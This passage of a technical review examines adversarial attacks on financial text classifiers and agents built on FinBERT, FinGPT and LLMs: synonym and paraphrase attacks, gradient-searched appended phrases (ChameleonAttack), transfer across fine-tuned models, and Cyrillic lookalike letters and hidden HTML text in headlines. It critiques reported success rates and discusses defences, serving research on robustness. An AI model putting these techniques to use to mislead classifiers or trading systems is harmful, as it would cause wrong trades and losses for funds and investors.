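A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a sentence's embedding is the average of its words' embeddings, all of which have the same length, and the ten words of the sentence are unrelated to one another. If one word changes, the similarity between the old and new sentences is

(9 + s) / 10

where s is the similarity between the old word and the new one. "Rose" and "fell" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so embeddings learned from context often place them close together. If s is 0.7, the two sentences have a similarity of 0.97, though one reports good news and the other bad. An honest paraphrase that replaces four words with synonyms, each also at 0.7, would have a similarity of only 0.88. A strict threshold would reject the honest paraphrase and accept the reversal.

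Real sentence embeddings are more sophisticated than an average, and some researchers use word embeddings adjusted to move words with opposite meanings farther apart. But *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which is commonly used to compare sentences, has a correlation of only 0.78 with the scores on a standard similarity benchmark.

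Morris and colleagues asked people to judge the output of two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes, and both had high reported success rates. The attacked models classified film and business reviews as positive or negative. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" two texts were, which is a poor question because sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning.

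TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. One rewrite changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake. A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the rewrites overall. People asked to identify which film-review sentences a computer had altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

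The researchers then ran TextFooler's search again under stricter rules. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required each rewritten sentence to have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original, and rejected any rewrite with a new grammatical error. They had chosen both thresholds by asking people which rewrites kept the meaning. The table shows the success rates against BERT. In the last two datasets, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

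| Dataset | Original rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4. The word-similarity rule made the most difference. Removing it raised success rates back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check raised them by less than two percentage points. Most of the original successes had therefore depended on replacements that weren't really synonyms.

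These results are most relevant to Xie and colleagues' attack on stock predictors, which took its synonyms from GloVe, an embedding not specifically designed to separate words with opposite meanings. The attack might succeed much less often under similar rules.

The figures for FinBERT and FinGPT can't be reduced by the same proportion, because GPT-4o rewrites whole sentences and can keep them fluent and accurate. Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would withstand paraphrases that preserve meaning, and Leippold and Turetken later tested something close to this. Human judges could settle how many of the successes count, and *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate that includes only rewrites people accept as having the same meaning. If people rejected a third of the successful FinBERT paraphrases on the PhraseBank, the rate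 would fall from 30% to 20%, which would still be a serious weakness.

### What the annotators' disagreements mean for these results

When a sentence is close to the boundary between two labels, rewording it can change the correct label through emphasis alone, and much of the PhraseBank is close to a boundary. In the version that Balakrishnan and colleagues used, annotators agreed unanimously on only 2,262 of the 4,840 sentences (47%). Unanimous agreement was least common for positive sentences, at about 42%, compared with about half for negative and neutral ones.

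Most of this disagreement was about whether mildly good news was positive or neutral. FinGPT's typical error is to switch from positive to neutral, so its errors are harder to interpret than FinBERT's switches from positive to negative.

A classifier that gives two equivalent sentences different labels is inconsistent, even if people disagree about which label is right. Two analysts may differ over whether a sentence is positive or neutral, but each should label an equivalent sentence the same way. Their disagreement matters only where the paraphrase might have shifted the emphasis enough to justify a different label. A more recent study largely avoids this problem by testing only sentences that all annotators labeled the same way.

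### Why such paraphrases exist

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, explain paraphrases of this kind mathematically. An attack involves a reference model, used as a proxy for meaning, and a victim model. The two models differ in which sentences they place close together, so the attacker looks for a paraphrase that barely moves the sentence's embedding in the reference model but moves it a long way in the victim.

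Text changes in jumps, but the theory approximates small rewordings as smooth movements. Let u be a list of numbers that describes how far a rewording goes in each of several directions. The squared movement of the embedding is then approximately uᵀBu in the reference model and uᵀAu in the victim, where the tables of numbers A and B record how sensitive each model is to each direction. The best direction for the attacker is the one that maximises

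(uᵀAu) / (uᵀBu)

The maximum of this ratio, λ*, is the top generalised eigenvalue. If the attacker may move the reference embedding by at most η, the victim's embedding can move by as much as η√λ*.

Suppose a sentence can change in only two directions, by reordering its words or by replacing the verb "narrowed" with "fell". Say one unit of either change moves the reference embedding by 1, but moves FinBERT's embedding by 1 for the word order and 10 for the verb. The ratio of the squared movements, FinBERT's to the reference's, is then 1 in the first direction and 100 in the second, so λ* is 100. With a budget of 0.05, changing the verb moves FinBERT's embedding by 0.5, compared with 0.05 for changing the word order.

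To change the label, the embedding must also cross the boundary between two labels. Let γ be its distance from the nearest boundary, and √Σ the furthest it can move towards that boundary for each unit of budget. The label changes if

η√Σ > γ

The smallest budget that works is therefore Z = γ/√Σ. If a sentence lies γ = 0.3 from the boundary and √Σ = 2, the attacker needs a budget of 0.15. A sentence may be fragile because it lies close to the boundary or because some way of rewording it changes the classifier's score more than it should.

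Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, with a Sentence-BERT model as the reference. They sampled 200 PhraseBank sentences that annotators had labelled unanimously and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. With real paraphrases, λ* was typically about 30 times as large as Σ. The rewordings that moved FinBERT's embedding furthest mostly moved it in directions that don't affect the label, so a measure based on λ* alone greatly exaggerates the danger.

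They generated the paraphrases with Leippold and Turetken's attack, keeping up to 40 for each of 185 sentences. Trying four randomly chosen paraphrases per sentence produced a successful attack on about 11% of the sentences, compared with 31% for 25 paraphrases and 39% for all of them. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a sentence is safe, because a longer search might succeed. The smooth approximation predicted far more successes, up to 97%, partly because few real paraphrases lie in the most damaging direction and partly because the approximation becomes less accurate for larger changes.

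Z was better at ranking sentences than at predicting the exact budget. Given one sentence that an attack could change within a typical budget and one that it couldn't, ranking by Z identified the more fragile one 91% of the time. The correlation between Z and the smallest budget that worked was 0.58. That correlation supposedly covers the 184 sentences whose label changed, which is hard to reconcile with a 39% success rate on 185 sentences, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution.

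*Tripping up sentiment indicators*, from the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, argues that a deliberate attack on a hedge fund would usually require breaking into its news feed, and that the larger concern is how sensitive the models are to small differences in journalists' wording. If four random paraphrases change the label for 11% of sentences, a single one must change it for between 3% and 11%. That is far below the rates for a targeted search, but a fund that scores thousands of headlines a day would still get many wrong labels from wording alone.

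Like the similarity measures it relies on, the theory can mistake a change in meaning for a harmless rewording. If "rose" becomes "fell", a general-purpose reference model may move the sentence only a little, while a good sentiment classifier should move it a long way. Under the theory, this correct response counts as a weakness. A large λ* can therefore mean either that a classifier overreacts to harmless changes or that it responds correctly to important ones, and someone has to read the paraphrases to tell which. Leippold and Turetken's ratio has the same problem, because it can rank a reversed claim above a faithful paraphrase.

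### Random errors and retraining

Before language models made fluent rewriting easy, researchers often tested robustness with random errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues corrupted the PhraseBank with typing errors, stray characters, missing words, letters replaced by similar-looking digits, and words swapped for their opposites. They wanted to compare full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of BERT's 108 million parameters, with prefix tuning, which trains only about 371,000 additional ones.

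Most of the errors had little effect on fine-tuned BERT. With typing errors in half the words, its accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 83.5%. The prefix-tuned model's accuracy fell further, from 86.9% to 81.4%. Swapping words for their opposites had the largest effect, reducing the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 73.8%.

The researchers put the errors into the training data and tested the models on clean sentences, so these numbers don't measure resistance to attack. An attacker gives altered text to a model that has already been trained. The design also explains the results. A misspelt sentence about falling sales still has the right label, so the model can learn from it, and random errors in different sentences don't all push the model the same way. A sentence whose verbs now mean the opposite keeps its old label, so the model learns something false. An attacker choosing from 25 paraphrases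 picks one that the model handles badly, and that paraphrase contains no errors to clean up.

One remedy is to add successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels. Leippold and Turetken propose this for financial classifiers, but results on film reviews are discouraging. Morris and colleagues retrained BERT with 7,382 rewrites from TextFooler, and separately with 825 from their stricter version. Neither retrained model was significantly harder to fool with attacks on new sentences than the original, and the TextFooler rewrites slightly reduced accuracy on normal text. GPT-4o's paraphrases might be better training material, since they contain fewer damaged sentences, and examples such as "the net loss fell" target a specific classification error. A fair test would run a new search for attacks on the retrained classifier, because it could have learned only the old paraphrases.

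Leippold and Turetken also suggest combining classifiers of different designs, so that a paraphrase found for one would have to mislead the others too. Third, they propose converting every sentence into a standard form before scoring it, which would remove the choice of wording that the attack exploits. tommijohnsen objects that financial language has no such standard form. A firm could have a language model do the conversion, but would then depend on that model to preserve every sentence's meaning.

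## Computer-searched phrases and their effect on models the attacker cannot see

The paraphrase attack on FinBERT starts with fluent sentences and looks for one that the classifier gets wrong. ChameleonAttack first searches the model's vocabulary for a string of words that pushes the output towards the wrong answer, even if the string is gibberish. A language model then turns the string into readable English. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93.4% against FinBERT.

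The attacker appends the phrase to an existing text, so this is a replacement attack. The attacker must be able to alter the text, as its author or an intruder could.

### Searching between words

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. FinBERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10⁴⁴ different phrases of ten tokens, far too many to try. The search therefore needs a score to guide it, and ChameleonAttack uses this one:

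L(s) = sum over k of CE(M(x + s + y₁ … yₖ₋₁), yₖ)

Here x is the original text, s is the added phrase, M is the victim model, and y is the output the attacker wants, split into tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. CE is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives an answer a low probability. A sentiment classifier returns a single label, so the sum has only one term, the negative logarithm of the wanted label's probability. A lower L means a stronger attack. For example, if a phrase raises the probability of "positive" from 5% to 60%, L falls from 3.0 to 0.5.

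Xie and colleagues mixed synonyms to make a gradient search possible in their tweet attack, and ChameleonAttack does the same with tokens from the whole vocabulary. During the search, each position in the phrase can hold any blend of tokens with shares that add up to 1, such as 60% of one token and 40% of another. The program adjusts these shares to reduce L.

Liu and colleagues say they prove that the best score in this continuous space, L*_C, is a lower bound on the best score with real tokens, L*_D:

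L*_C ≤ L*_D

A real token is a blend with a 100% share of one token, so the continuous space includes every real phrase, and searching this larger space can't make the best result worse. Suppose a one-token phrase could be either A, which scores 0.9, or B, which scores 0.8, and an even blend of the two scores 0.3. Lower scores are better, so the best real token scores 0.8, while the best point in the continuous space scores 0.3 or lower.

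The bound limits how well an attack can do but doesn't guarantee that any real phrase will come close, although Liu and colleagues present it as the foundation of their method. The smooth approximation used by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari likewise predicted far more successful attacks than real paraphrases achieved. The bound may be more useful to a defender, because if even the best blend failed, no real phrase of that length could work. But a gradient search can miss the best blend, so a failed search doesn't prove that a model is safe.

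The program then has to return to real tokens without losing the effect. Choosing the token with the largest share at each position often weakens the attack, so ChameleonAttack reduces the number of tokens in each blend as the attack improves. The number it keeps is

S = e^(number of output tokens that are still wrong)

With two output tokens wrong, S is 7.39, so the program keeps eight tokens 39% of the time and seven otherwise. It sets the shares of all other tokens to zero and rescales the kept shares to add up to 1. When the whole output is what the attacker wants, S is 1 and each position holds one real token. For a classifier that returns a single label, S can only be 2.72 or 1, so the number of tokens kept falls gradually only for models that write longer answers.

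On the PhraseBank, the full method succeeded against FinBERT 92.5% of the time. The rate fell to 81.5% when the blends always kept ten tokens, and to 72.8% when the program just took the largest share.

In the last step, a version of T5, a language model that converts one text into another, rewrites the token string as fluent English. An earlier attack handled fluency during the search itself. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replaced tokens inside a text and minimised

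attack loss + a × improbability of the text + b × distance from the original meaning

where a and b set the weight of each penalty. This attack reduced BERT's accuracy at sorting news items by topic from 95.1% to 2.5%. The penalties didn't always protect the meaning, and in one altered item the European Union's membership talks with Turkey became talks with Barcelona. ChameleonAttack's score has neither penalty, so keeping the meaning is left entirely to the translation step.

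### The success rates and what they count

Liu and colleagues used three datasets: the PhraseBank, roughly 9,500 tweets about news, and 10,000 social media and forum posts labelled bullish or bearish. Splitting each dataset by label gives eight groups, and the table shows the lowest and highest success rates among them. RoBERTa is a general-purpose model related to BERT.

| Method | BERT | FinBERT | FinGPT | RoBERTa |
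|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 9.1–12.3% | 6.1–8.7% | 8.1–10.6% | 12.3–15.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 20.1–22.4% | 16.3–18.6% | 18.2–20.8% | 23.1–25.7% |
| GCG | 68.1–71.6% | 73.2–76.3% | 75.3–78.4% | 58.1–61.4% |
| AmpleGCG | 77.6–81.0% | 82.1–85.6% | 83.9–87.5% | 67.7–70.7% |
| ChameleonAttack | 88.2–90.5% | 91.3–93.4% | 89.2–92.3% | 84.5–86.7% |

TextFooler swaps words for synonyms. AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to choose tokens to add, and AmpleGCG is a model trained to generate phrases like GCG's. ChameleonAttack also uses a gradient search, and when Liu and colleagues replaced it with a random search, the attack's success rate on the PhraseBank fell to 12.3%.

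*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn to measure the change in the model's confidence, then replaces the most influential words first. In tests on five datasets, it overturned between 80% and 93% of BERT's correct answers. On Yelp reviews, for example, BERT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a surprisingly low 50.9% for TextFooler on the PhraseBank. Financial text may be harder to attack, but this version of TextFooler was also limited in the number of queries it could make.

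A stricter rule about preserving meaning could explain the difference, because TextFooler's success rate fell to similar levels under the rules set by Morris and colleagues. Liu and colleagues don't report which rules they gave TextFooler. ChameleonAttack's texts averaged only 0.85 in similarity to the originals, well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues required, so the comparison was unfair if TextFooler had to meet that standard. The table is therefore weak evidence that searched phrases are ten times as effective as synonyms.

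Liu and colleagues also attacked three financial agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in several steps. They ran each agent on three published models: Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Falcon-7B. The results for an agent called FinRobot were typical:

| Model inside FinRobot | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reported success rate | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
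| Llama 3.1-8B | 77% | 30% | 48% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | 36.2% | 53% | 60% |
| Falcon-7B | 57% | 19% | 38% | 67% |

The reported success rate for agents is the fall in accuracy in percentage points, while for classifiers it is the share of attempts that succeeded, so the two can't be compared. The agents' figure also makes weak models look robust. Falcon-7B has the lowest rate in the table only because it had fewer correct answers to lose. The last column divides the fall by the original accuracy, and Falcon-7B did worst by that measure. These shares are minimums, because any wrong answer that the attack happened to correct would offset the loss of a right one.

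It is also doubtful that the agents were predicting share prices. Tweet-based predictors reach about 60% accuracy at best, so 89.4% would be extraordinary. Liu and colleagues drew the agents' questions from the same three datasets, whose labels record sentiment, so the agents were probably judging the tone of news.

### Whether the added phrase changes the meaning

A synonym swap is meant to preserve the information in a text, but an added phrase can introduce new information. Liu and colleagues print one original sentence, in which the drug company Orion reports lower quarterly earnings after spending more on research and marketing, but they don't print an altered version. If the added phrase mentioned strong early sales of a new drug, an investor would also feel more positive, and FinBERT's new label would be correct. The attack would then have worked by adding a false claim, not by causing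 FinBERT to misclassify the text.

The search could easily produce such phrases. Tokens that raise the probability of "positive" are likely to include words that FinBERT learned to associate with good news, and the translation step could turn those words into a sentence that reports good news.

One of the paper's tests fits this explanation. The success rate was 93.1% without the translation step and 92.5% with it. The raw strings scored 1.3 out of 5 for naturalness, so T5 must have rewritten them heavily. If the attack relied on quirks in how FinBERT handles particular tokens, this rewriting should have ruined many of the phrases, whereas a general tone of good or bad news would survive it. Still, T5 may have learned to keep the tokens that matter, and it is hard to tell without examples.

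The checks on meaning were weak. A language model rated the naturalness of the final texts at 4.5 out of 5, and the similarity score of 0.85 came from comparing embeddings, which is not a reliable test of meaning. Liu and colleagues conclude that human evaluators couldn't notice the changes, but they report no test with people. A useful control would add an ordinary sentence with the opposite sentiment, written without a search. If that also changed FinBERT's label nine times out of ten, the search would have contributed nothing.

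The same doubt applies to the tests of defences. Removing text to which a language model assigns low probability lowered ChameleonAttack's success rate on FinBERT from 92.5% to 88.0%. A detector trained to recognise adversarial text lowered it to 85.0%, and retraining FinBERT on such text lowered it to 75.0%. If many of the phrases are just fluent false claims, we should not expect any of these defences to stop them.

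Some of the detection figures are also hard to reconcile. The detector caught 81% of TextFooler's texts, yet TextFooler's success rate fell only from 7.0% to 4.5%. Both figures can be right only if the detector caught most of the failed attacks but missed nearly two-thirds of the successful ones.

### Practising on a public model

ChameleonAttack needs the target model's weights, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against closed systems. An attacker without the weights has to develop the attack on a public model and rely on it transferring to the target. This can work because models trained on similar text often learn similar associations, including wrong ones.

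Attacks tuned on one model can be very effective against another when the attacker can keep trying. Guo and colleagues tuned their attack on GPT-2, an early language model with published weights, then drew up to 1,000 versions of each text and tried them on BERT until one worked. BERT's accuracy on news topics fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, with an average of 107 tries per text. On Yelp reviews, it fell from 97.3% to 2.6%, with an average of 43 tries. The attack also worked on three other models, including RoBERTa. The attacker needed to see only the label each model returned, not the model's confidence. Versions that stayed closer to the original meaning took more tries.

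A trading firm's model doesn't return labels to outsiders, so an attacker can't tell which version worked. Jin and colleagues tested something closer to that situation by building each altered text on one model and giving it unchanged to another. Film reviews that had fooled one model fooled a second only 10% to 25% of the time. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled a simpler network, compared with 90.9% of ordinary reviews. Transfer was stronger in the task of judging whether one short sentence follows from another, with the second model wrong 32% to 51% of the time.

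There is little direct evidence on financial text. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) describes three short texts about possible bankruptcy that BERT labelled positive with 75% to 90% confidence. Electra, a model of related design, made the same mistake with only 50% to 53% confidence. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labelled all three correctly. The texts differ from one another by a single word. The procedure also searched for texts that fool at least two of four models, so some transfer was guaranteed.

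### Weaknesses inherited through fine-tuning

A hidden model may be closely related to a public one, and a fine-tuned model keeps much of what its base model learned. Qin, Li and colleagues studied this on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024).

In a collection of 45,688 text classifiers, about 65% were based on another model, and the 20 most popular accounted for 86% of downloads. FinBERT had 1.37 million downloads in a month and 26 direct descendants in the collection. Another classifier for financial news had 5.7 million downloads. One program can download a model many times, so these figures don't measure the number of users. But an attacker who finds a phrase that fools a popular model could mislead many of its users at once, and perhaps some users of its descendants.

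Qin and colleagues ran six kinds of attack on 20 classifiers, including ten pairs of parent and child models. The average success rate was 52.7%. In the eight pairs with a BERT design, the child was easier to fool than its parent, by 16.8 percentage points on average. In the two Electra pairs, the child was harder to fool. Qin and colleagues suggest that Electra's training, in which it learns to detect replaced words, may help it resist this kind of attack.

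Qin and colleagues also examined whether the same texts are vulnerable in both models. When an attack on a text had fooled the parent, an attack on the same text fooled the child 78.57% of the time, compared with 58.24% for texts in general. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 71.3%.) The 20-point difference is evidence that children inherit weaknesses, but it doesn't establish that an attacker can reuse an altered text unchanged. They appear to have rerun the attacks on the child, starting from the original texts, which would require access to the child.

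The study is also a poor guide to finance because all its test texts were film and product reviews. It lists three models derived from FinBERT: one for statements by the US central bank, one for cryptocurrency posts, and one for environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports. The ESG model sorts sentences by topic, so it has no correct answer for a film review.

The ESG model may not be FinBERT's child, because it seems to come from a different FinBERT, developed in Hong Kong. Qin and colleagues used ChatGPT to extract the parents' names from model descriptions. This was right for 97 of the 100 models they checked by hand, but a name that several models share is easy to get wrong. The ESG pair matters because the supposed child's success rate was more than 35 points above its parent's, one of the two largest increases in the study.

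### How much protection secrecy gives

A firm has good reasons to think its private model is safe from searched phrases. Outsiders can't calculate the model's gradients or query it, and TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries to attack a film-review sentence of about 20 words. The firm's trades reveal little about how its model scored one headline, because they also depend on prices and other news. An attacker therefore has to publish a phrase without testing it on the firm's model, and Jin and colleagues found that reviews altered to fool one model rarely fooled another.

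This argument is strongest for a firm that trained its own model on its own data. A firm that fine-tuned FinBERT has kept its own weights secret, but an attacker can download the model it started from. It is unknown how many firms fine-tune a public model, though doing so is much cheaper than training one from scratch.

Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by altering many items. If each altered item had a 10% chance of fooling a hidden model, and the chances were independent, 20 items would give an 88% chance that at least one worked. But the attacker wouldn't know which one, and a single wrong score among many may not lead to a trade. This would make the approach much less useful for profiting from a particular share at a particular time than for simply disrupting other firms' trading.

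If a firm tests attacks on its own model and they all fail, it can use a formula from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari to estimate how high the true success rate could still be. After n independent failures, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, or 3% after 100 failures. That limit applies only to the kind of attack the firm tried.

Keeping a model secret also doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't need access to it. The fabricated events in *Fake News, Real Crashes* influenced a language-model trader because of what they claimed, and false reports of decisions by regulators or auditors were among the most effective. If ChameleonAttack's phrases also work mainly through what they claim, they might transfer to other models better than phrases that exploit one model's quirks, because any competent model would react to the same false news.

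An inexpensive experiment that none of these studies ran could measure the risk from fine-tuning directly. Using financial text, researchers could build phrases using FinBERT, have people confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and test each phrase once on a model fine-tuned from FinBERT, such as the cryptocurrency model.

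## Lookalike letters and hidden text in headlines

The attacks described so far change words that a reader can see, and the most effective of them require access to a model's weights. An attacker who can alter a web page or press release can instead change only the text the computer receives. The headline looks the same on screen, and the attacker doesn't need a model to practise on.

### Why a person and a program can receive different text

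Computers store text as numbers. In Unicode, the standard that gives a number to nearly every character in use, the Latin letter "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic letter of the same shape is 1,072. Common fonts draw the two alike, and W3C's *HTML Document Representation*, a chapter of the technical standard for web pages, allows both alphabets in the same document. A program that compares the numbers treats a company name with one Cyrillic lookalike as a different word, even though a reader sees the same name.

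Tokenisation makes this worse for language models. A familiar name normally becomes one or a few tokens, whose embeddings the model has learned from many examples. If the name contains a letter from another alphabet, the tokeniser may split it into rare fragments or replace it with a marker for unknown words. The model then has little information linking the headline to the company.

The effect of lookalike letters depends on the task. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a test of a RoBERTa-based detector of machine-written text, which recognised every sample before any letters were swapped. With about 15 swaps per text, the detector missed 13% of the samples. With about 60, it missed 41%, and further swaps made no difference. A detector can still use the rest of the text, whereas a program that looks for a company's name may depend on a single word.

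Web pages also contain markup, the code that tells a browser how to display the text. Markup can hide text, and many websites use it to hide menus and pop-up messages. A scraper, a program that copies text from web pages, may collect the hidden text along with the visible text.

### Four invisible edits and a suggestion about company filings

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four kinds of edit that leave the visible text unchanged:

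| Edit | What a person sees | What the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letter | The usual word | A word with a different character in it |
| Invisible character | The usual text | An extra character within or between words |
| Reordering | Letters in the normal order | Letters in another order, with codes that rearrange them for display |
| Deletion | The usual text | Extra text, with codes that erase it from the display |

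The researchers could see each model's output but not its weights. Their program made at most five edits per text, starting with random ones and keeping the versions that worked best. Two of their five tasks resemble the two text steps in a news-trading system. In one, a BERT model found names and sorted them into types, such as people and organisations. With the most effective kind of edit, the model gave at least one word the label the researchers wanted in 90.2% of attempts.

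The other was a sentiment task, in which a DistilBERT model sorted sentences into six emotions. The best success rate was 79.2%. This includes some easy successes, because the researchers targeted each of the six emotions in turn, and in about one attempt in six the model would have chosen the target emotion without an attack. Invisible characters had no effect on either model, perhaps because the tokenisers ignored them.

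Boucher and colleagues also pointed out that search engines compare character codes, so a search for "lawsuit" may miss a document in which one letter of the word is a foreign lookalike. They suggested, but didn't test, that a dishonest company could use this to hide bad news in its filings from the specialist search engines that stock analysts use. The closest experiment is in *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which applied such edits to the evidence that an automatic fact-checker relies on. The edits often hid names and main verbs, and they disrupted both the search for evidence and the model's judgement of it.

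American companies would face an obstacle to using lookalike letters in their reports, which they file through EDGAR, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) system that accepts only HTML or plain text. According to the SEC's *Prepare an EDGAR Filing in Plain Text* (2024), foreign characters are invalid in plain-text filings. HTML filings are less restricted. Turner's *EDGAR HTML*, a help page for filing software, explains that a foreign character can be represented by a code made of ordinary ones. However, EDGAR's manual lists certain characters for this purpose, and Cyrillic letters may not be among them. Plain text still allows some lookalikes, because a capital "I" and a small "l" look the same in many fonts.

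### The attack on a trading system

Rizvani and colleagues applied the suggestion about filings to news headlines. Their attacker wants a fund to earn less money. He knows one share that the fund trades and that its system scores headlines, but he doesn't know which models the system uses, what other shares the fund holds or where the system gets its prices. He can alter headlines about that share on a single day, but not the articles beneath them, the prices or the models.

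On the chosen day, though, the attacker alters every headline about the share, which meant nine headlines for Nvidia on 1 August 2024. A dishonest editor could change all nine only if they came from the same publication, so this part of the experiment assumes more power than a single rogue employee would have. Most days would be easier, since the study's 6,012 headlines about ten companies over roughly 420 days average 1.4 per company per day.

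The target system combines price forecasts from an LSTM with sentiment scores from FinBERT. Rizvani and colleagues trained the LSTM on data from 2013 to 2023 and tested the system on the period from February 2024 to April 2025. They repeated the backtest for each share and each day with news about it, changing only the headlines, so any difference in the results came from the edits. The paper cites the 2023 FinBERT, but the settings in its appendix list Araci's earlier model, published by Prosus.

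The lookalike attack replaces every letter of the company's name that has a Cyrillic lookalike on the researchers' list. In "Nvidia", it replaces only one letter. The system matched eight of the nine Nvidia headlines to the company before the attack and none after it. Most of the sentiment scores barely changed, and the largest change was 0.22.

The hidden-text attack does not change the name, so the system still matches the headline and scores it together with the hidden phrase about losses and layoffs. All nine scores fell, and their average went from 0.50 to −0.89.

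Hiding a company's name changes the signal less than adding false bad news. If the system counts a day without recognised headlines as zero, losing all of one day's Nvidia news would lower the seven-day average by less than 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the hidden phrase. Still, either attack on a single day reduced the 14-month return by more than three percentage points on average.

### What counted as a failure

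In the lookalike attack, the system failed to match 5,957 of the 6,012 altered headlines (99.1%) to the right company.

Some of those headlines would have gone unmatched anyway, because the matching step was right only 90% of the time without an attack. One of the nine Nvidia headlines was unmatched from the start, and the edit didn't change its sentiment score. It probably didn't contain the company's name, so there was nothing to alter. Leaving out such headlines hardly changes the result, because the attack cut the number of matched headlines from about 5,400 to 55, a drop of roughly 99%.

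FinBERT may not have been the model that failed. The published FinBERT returns a sentiment label and can't answer questions, yet the matching step used a written prompt to request a ticker symbol. Rizvani and colleagues attribute the 99% to FinBERT without explaining how it answered this prompt. The prompt also included an instruction to reply "unrecognized" when there was no confident match, which may have caused some of the failures. A system that accepted less certain matches might lose fewer headlines, but it would also assign more of them to the wrong company.

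For the hidden-text attack, a failure is a score that changes from positive to negative or the reverse. The paper reports a failure rate of 65.6% in its results but 67% in its introduction. The count is slightly generous in at least one case, because it includes an almost neutral Nvidia headline whose score went from 0.035 to −0.945.

In another respect, the rate understates the effect, because the hidden phrase is always bad news and can't reverse a headline that was already negative. Two of the Nvidia headlines started at −0.29 and fell to −0.96, and neither counted as a failure. So the rate depends on how many headlines were positive. If three-quarters of the headlines had been positive, a rate of 65.6% would mean that the phrase reversed 87% of them.

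The system went wrong before FinBERT classified the headline, either by losing the company's name or by passing on words that no reader could see, so neither figure is a good measure of how well FinBERT understands financial language. A more accurate sentiment classifier wouldn't fix these errors, though some general-purpose models resisted both attacks better than FinBERT did.

### Whether altered headlines would reach a fund

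Rizvani and colleagues examined four popular code libraries for collecting text from web pages, with their mid-2025 default settings. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden text, while newspaper3k removed some of it. None converted lookalike letters. The researchers don't blame the libraries, which are meant to return what a page contains.

They also looked at three tools that traders use to build and test strategies. Backtrader passes headlines unchanged to the user's own code. OpenBB collects news from the web without cleaning it, and QuantConnect makes only minor changes to punctuation. The researchers told the platforms' maintainers about the weakness in September 2025 but don't report any replies.

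This review shows that the common tools offer little protection by default. Funds may still be protected, because a firm can add its own filter with a few lines of code, and nobody tested this by attacking a working fund.

The survey of 27 practitioners is weaker support because its question covered any kind of manipulated or malicious news and didn't mention invisible edits. Fifteen respondents thought it "somewhat realistic" that such news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and nine thought it "very realistic", but they could have been thinking of cases like the false Associated Press tweet.

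Another survey result makes the attack less plausible. Sixteen of the 27 respondents said data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for their models, and ten said an in-house team does (they could choose more than one answer). If a fund buys its news from an official source, it seems an attacker would have to break into that source, which Rizvani and colleagues themselves consider very unlikely. Their experiment doesn't address this problem, because they added the edits to genuine headlines after getting them from Refinitiv and assumed that nothing would remove the edits before they reached the model. They didn't know whether vendors clean the text they sell.

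An attacker may not need to break in, however, because vendors pass on text that other people wrote, as Refinitiv did with the Reuters headline about Nvidia. Companies write their own press releases, and news services distribute them. In 2000, several news services carried a fake press release about Emulex, an American maker of network equipment, and the share price collapsed before anyone corrected it. That release used ordinary letters, but one with a few Cyrillic letters could spread the same way if none of the news services or vendors converted them.

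Lookalike letters would probably survive transmission through a news feed better than hidden text. Any feed that accepts Unicode can carry a lookalike letter, but hidden text depends on markup, which plain-text feeds don't support. If a vendor removed the markup but kept the words, the false phrase would be visible in the headline. Hidden text is therefore mainly a danger to funds that scrape web pages, while lookalike letters could also affect funds that buy their news from vendors.

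Funds could check whether lookalike letters and hidden text get through to them, without attacking anyone, by searching their stored headlines for leftover markup or words that mix Latin and Cyrillic letters. Any match would prove that such text can get through, even if it was there by accident. If the search found nothing, that could mean either that the vendor removes such text or that nobody has tried to insert it.

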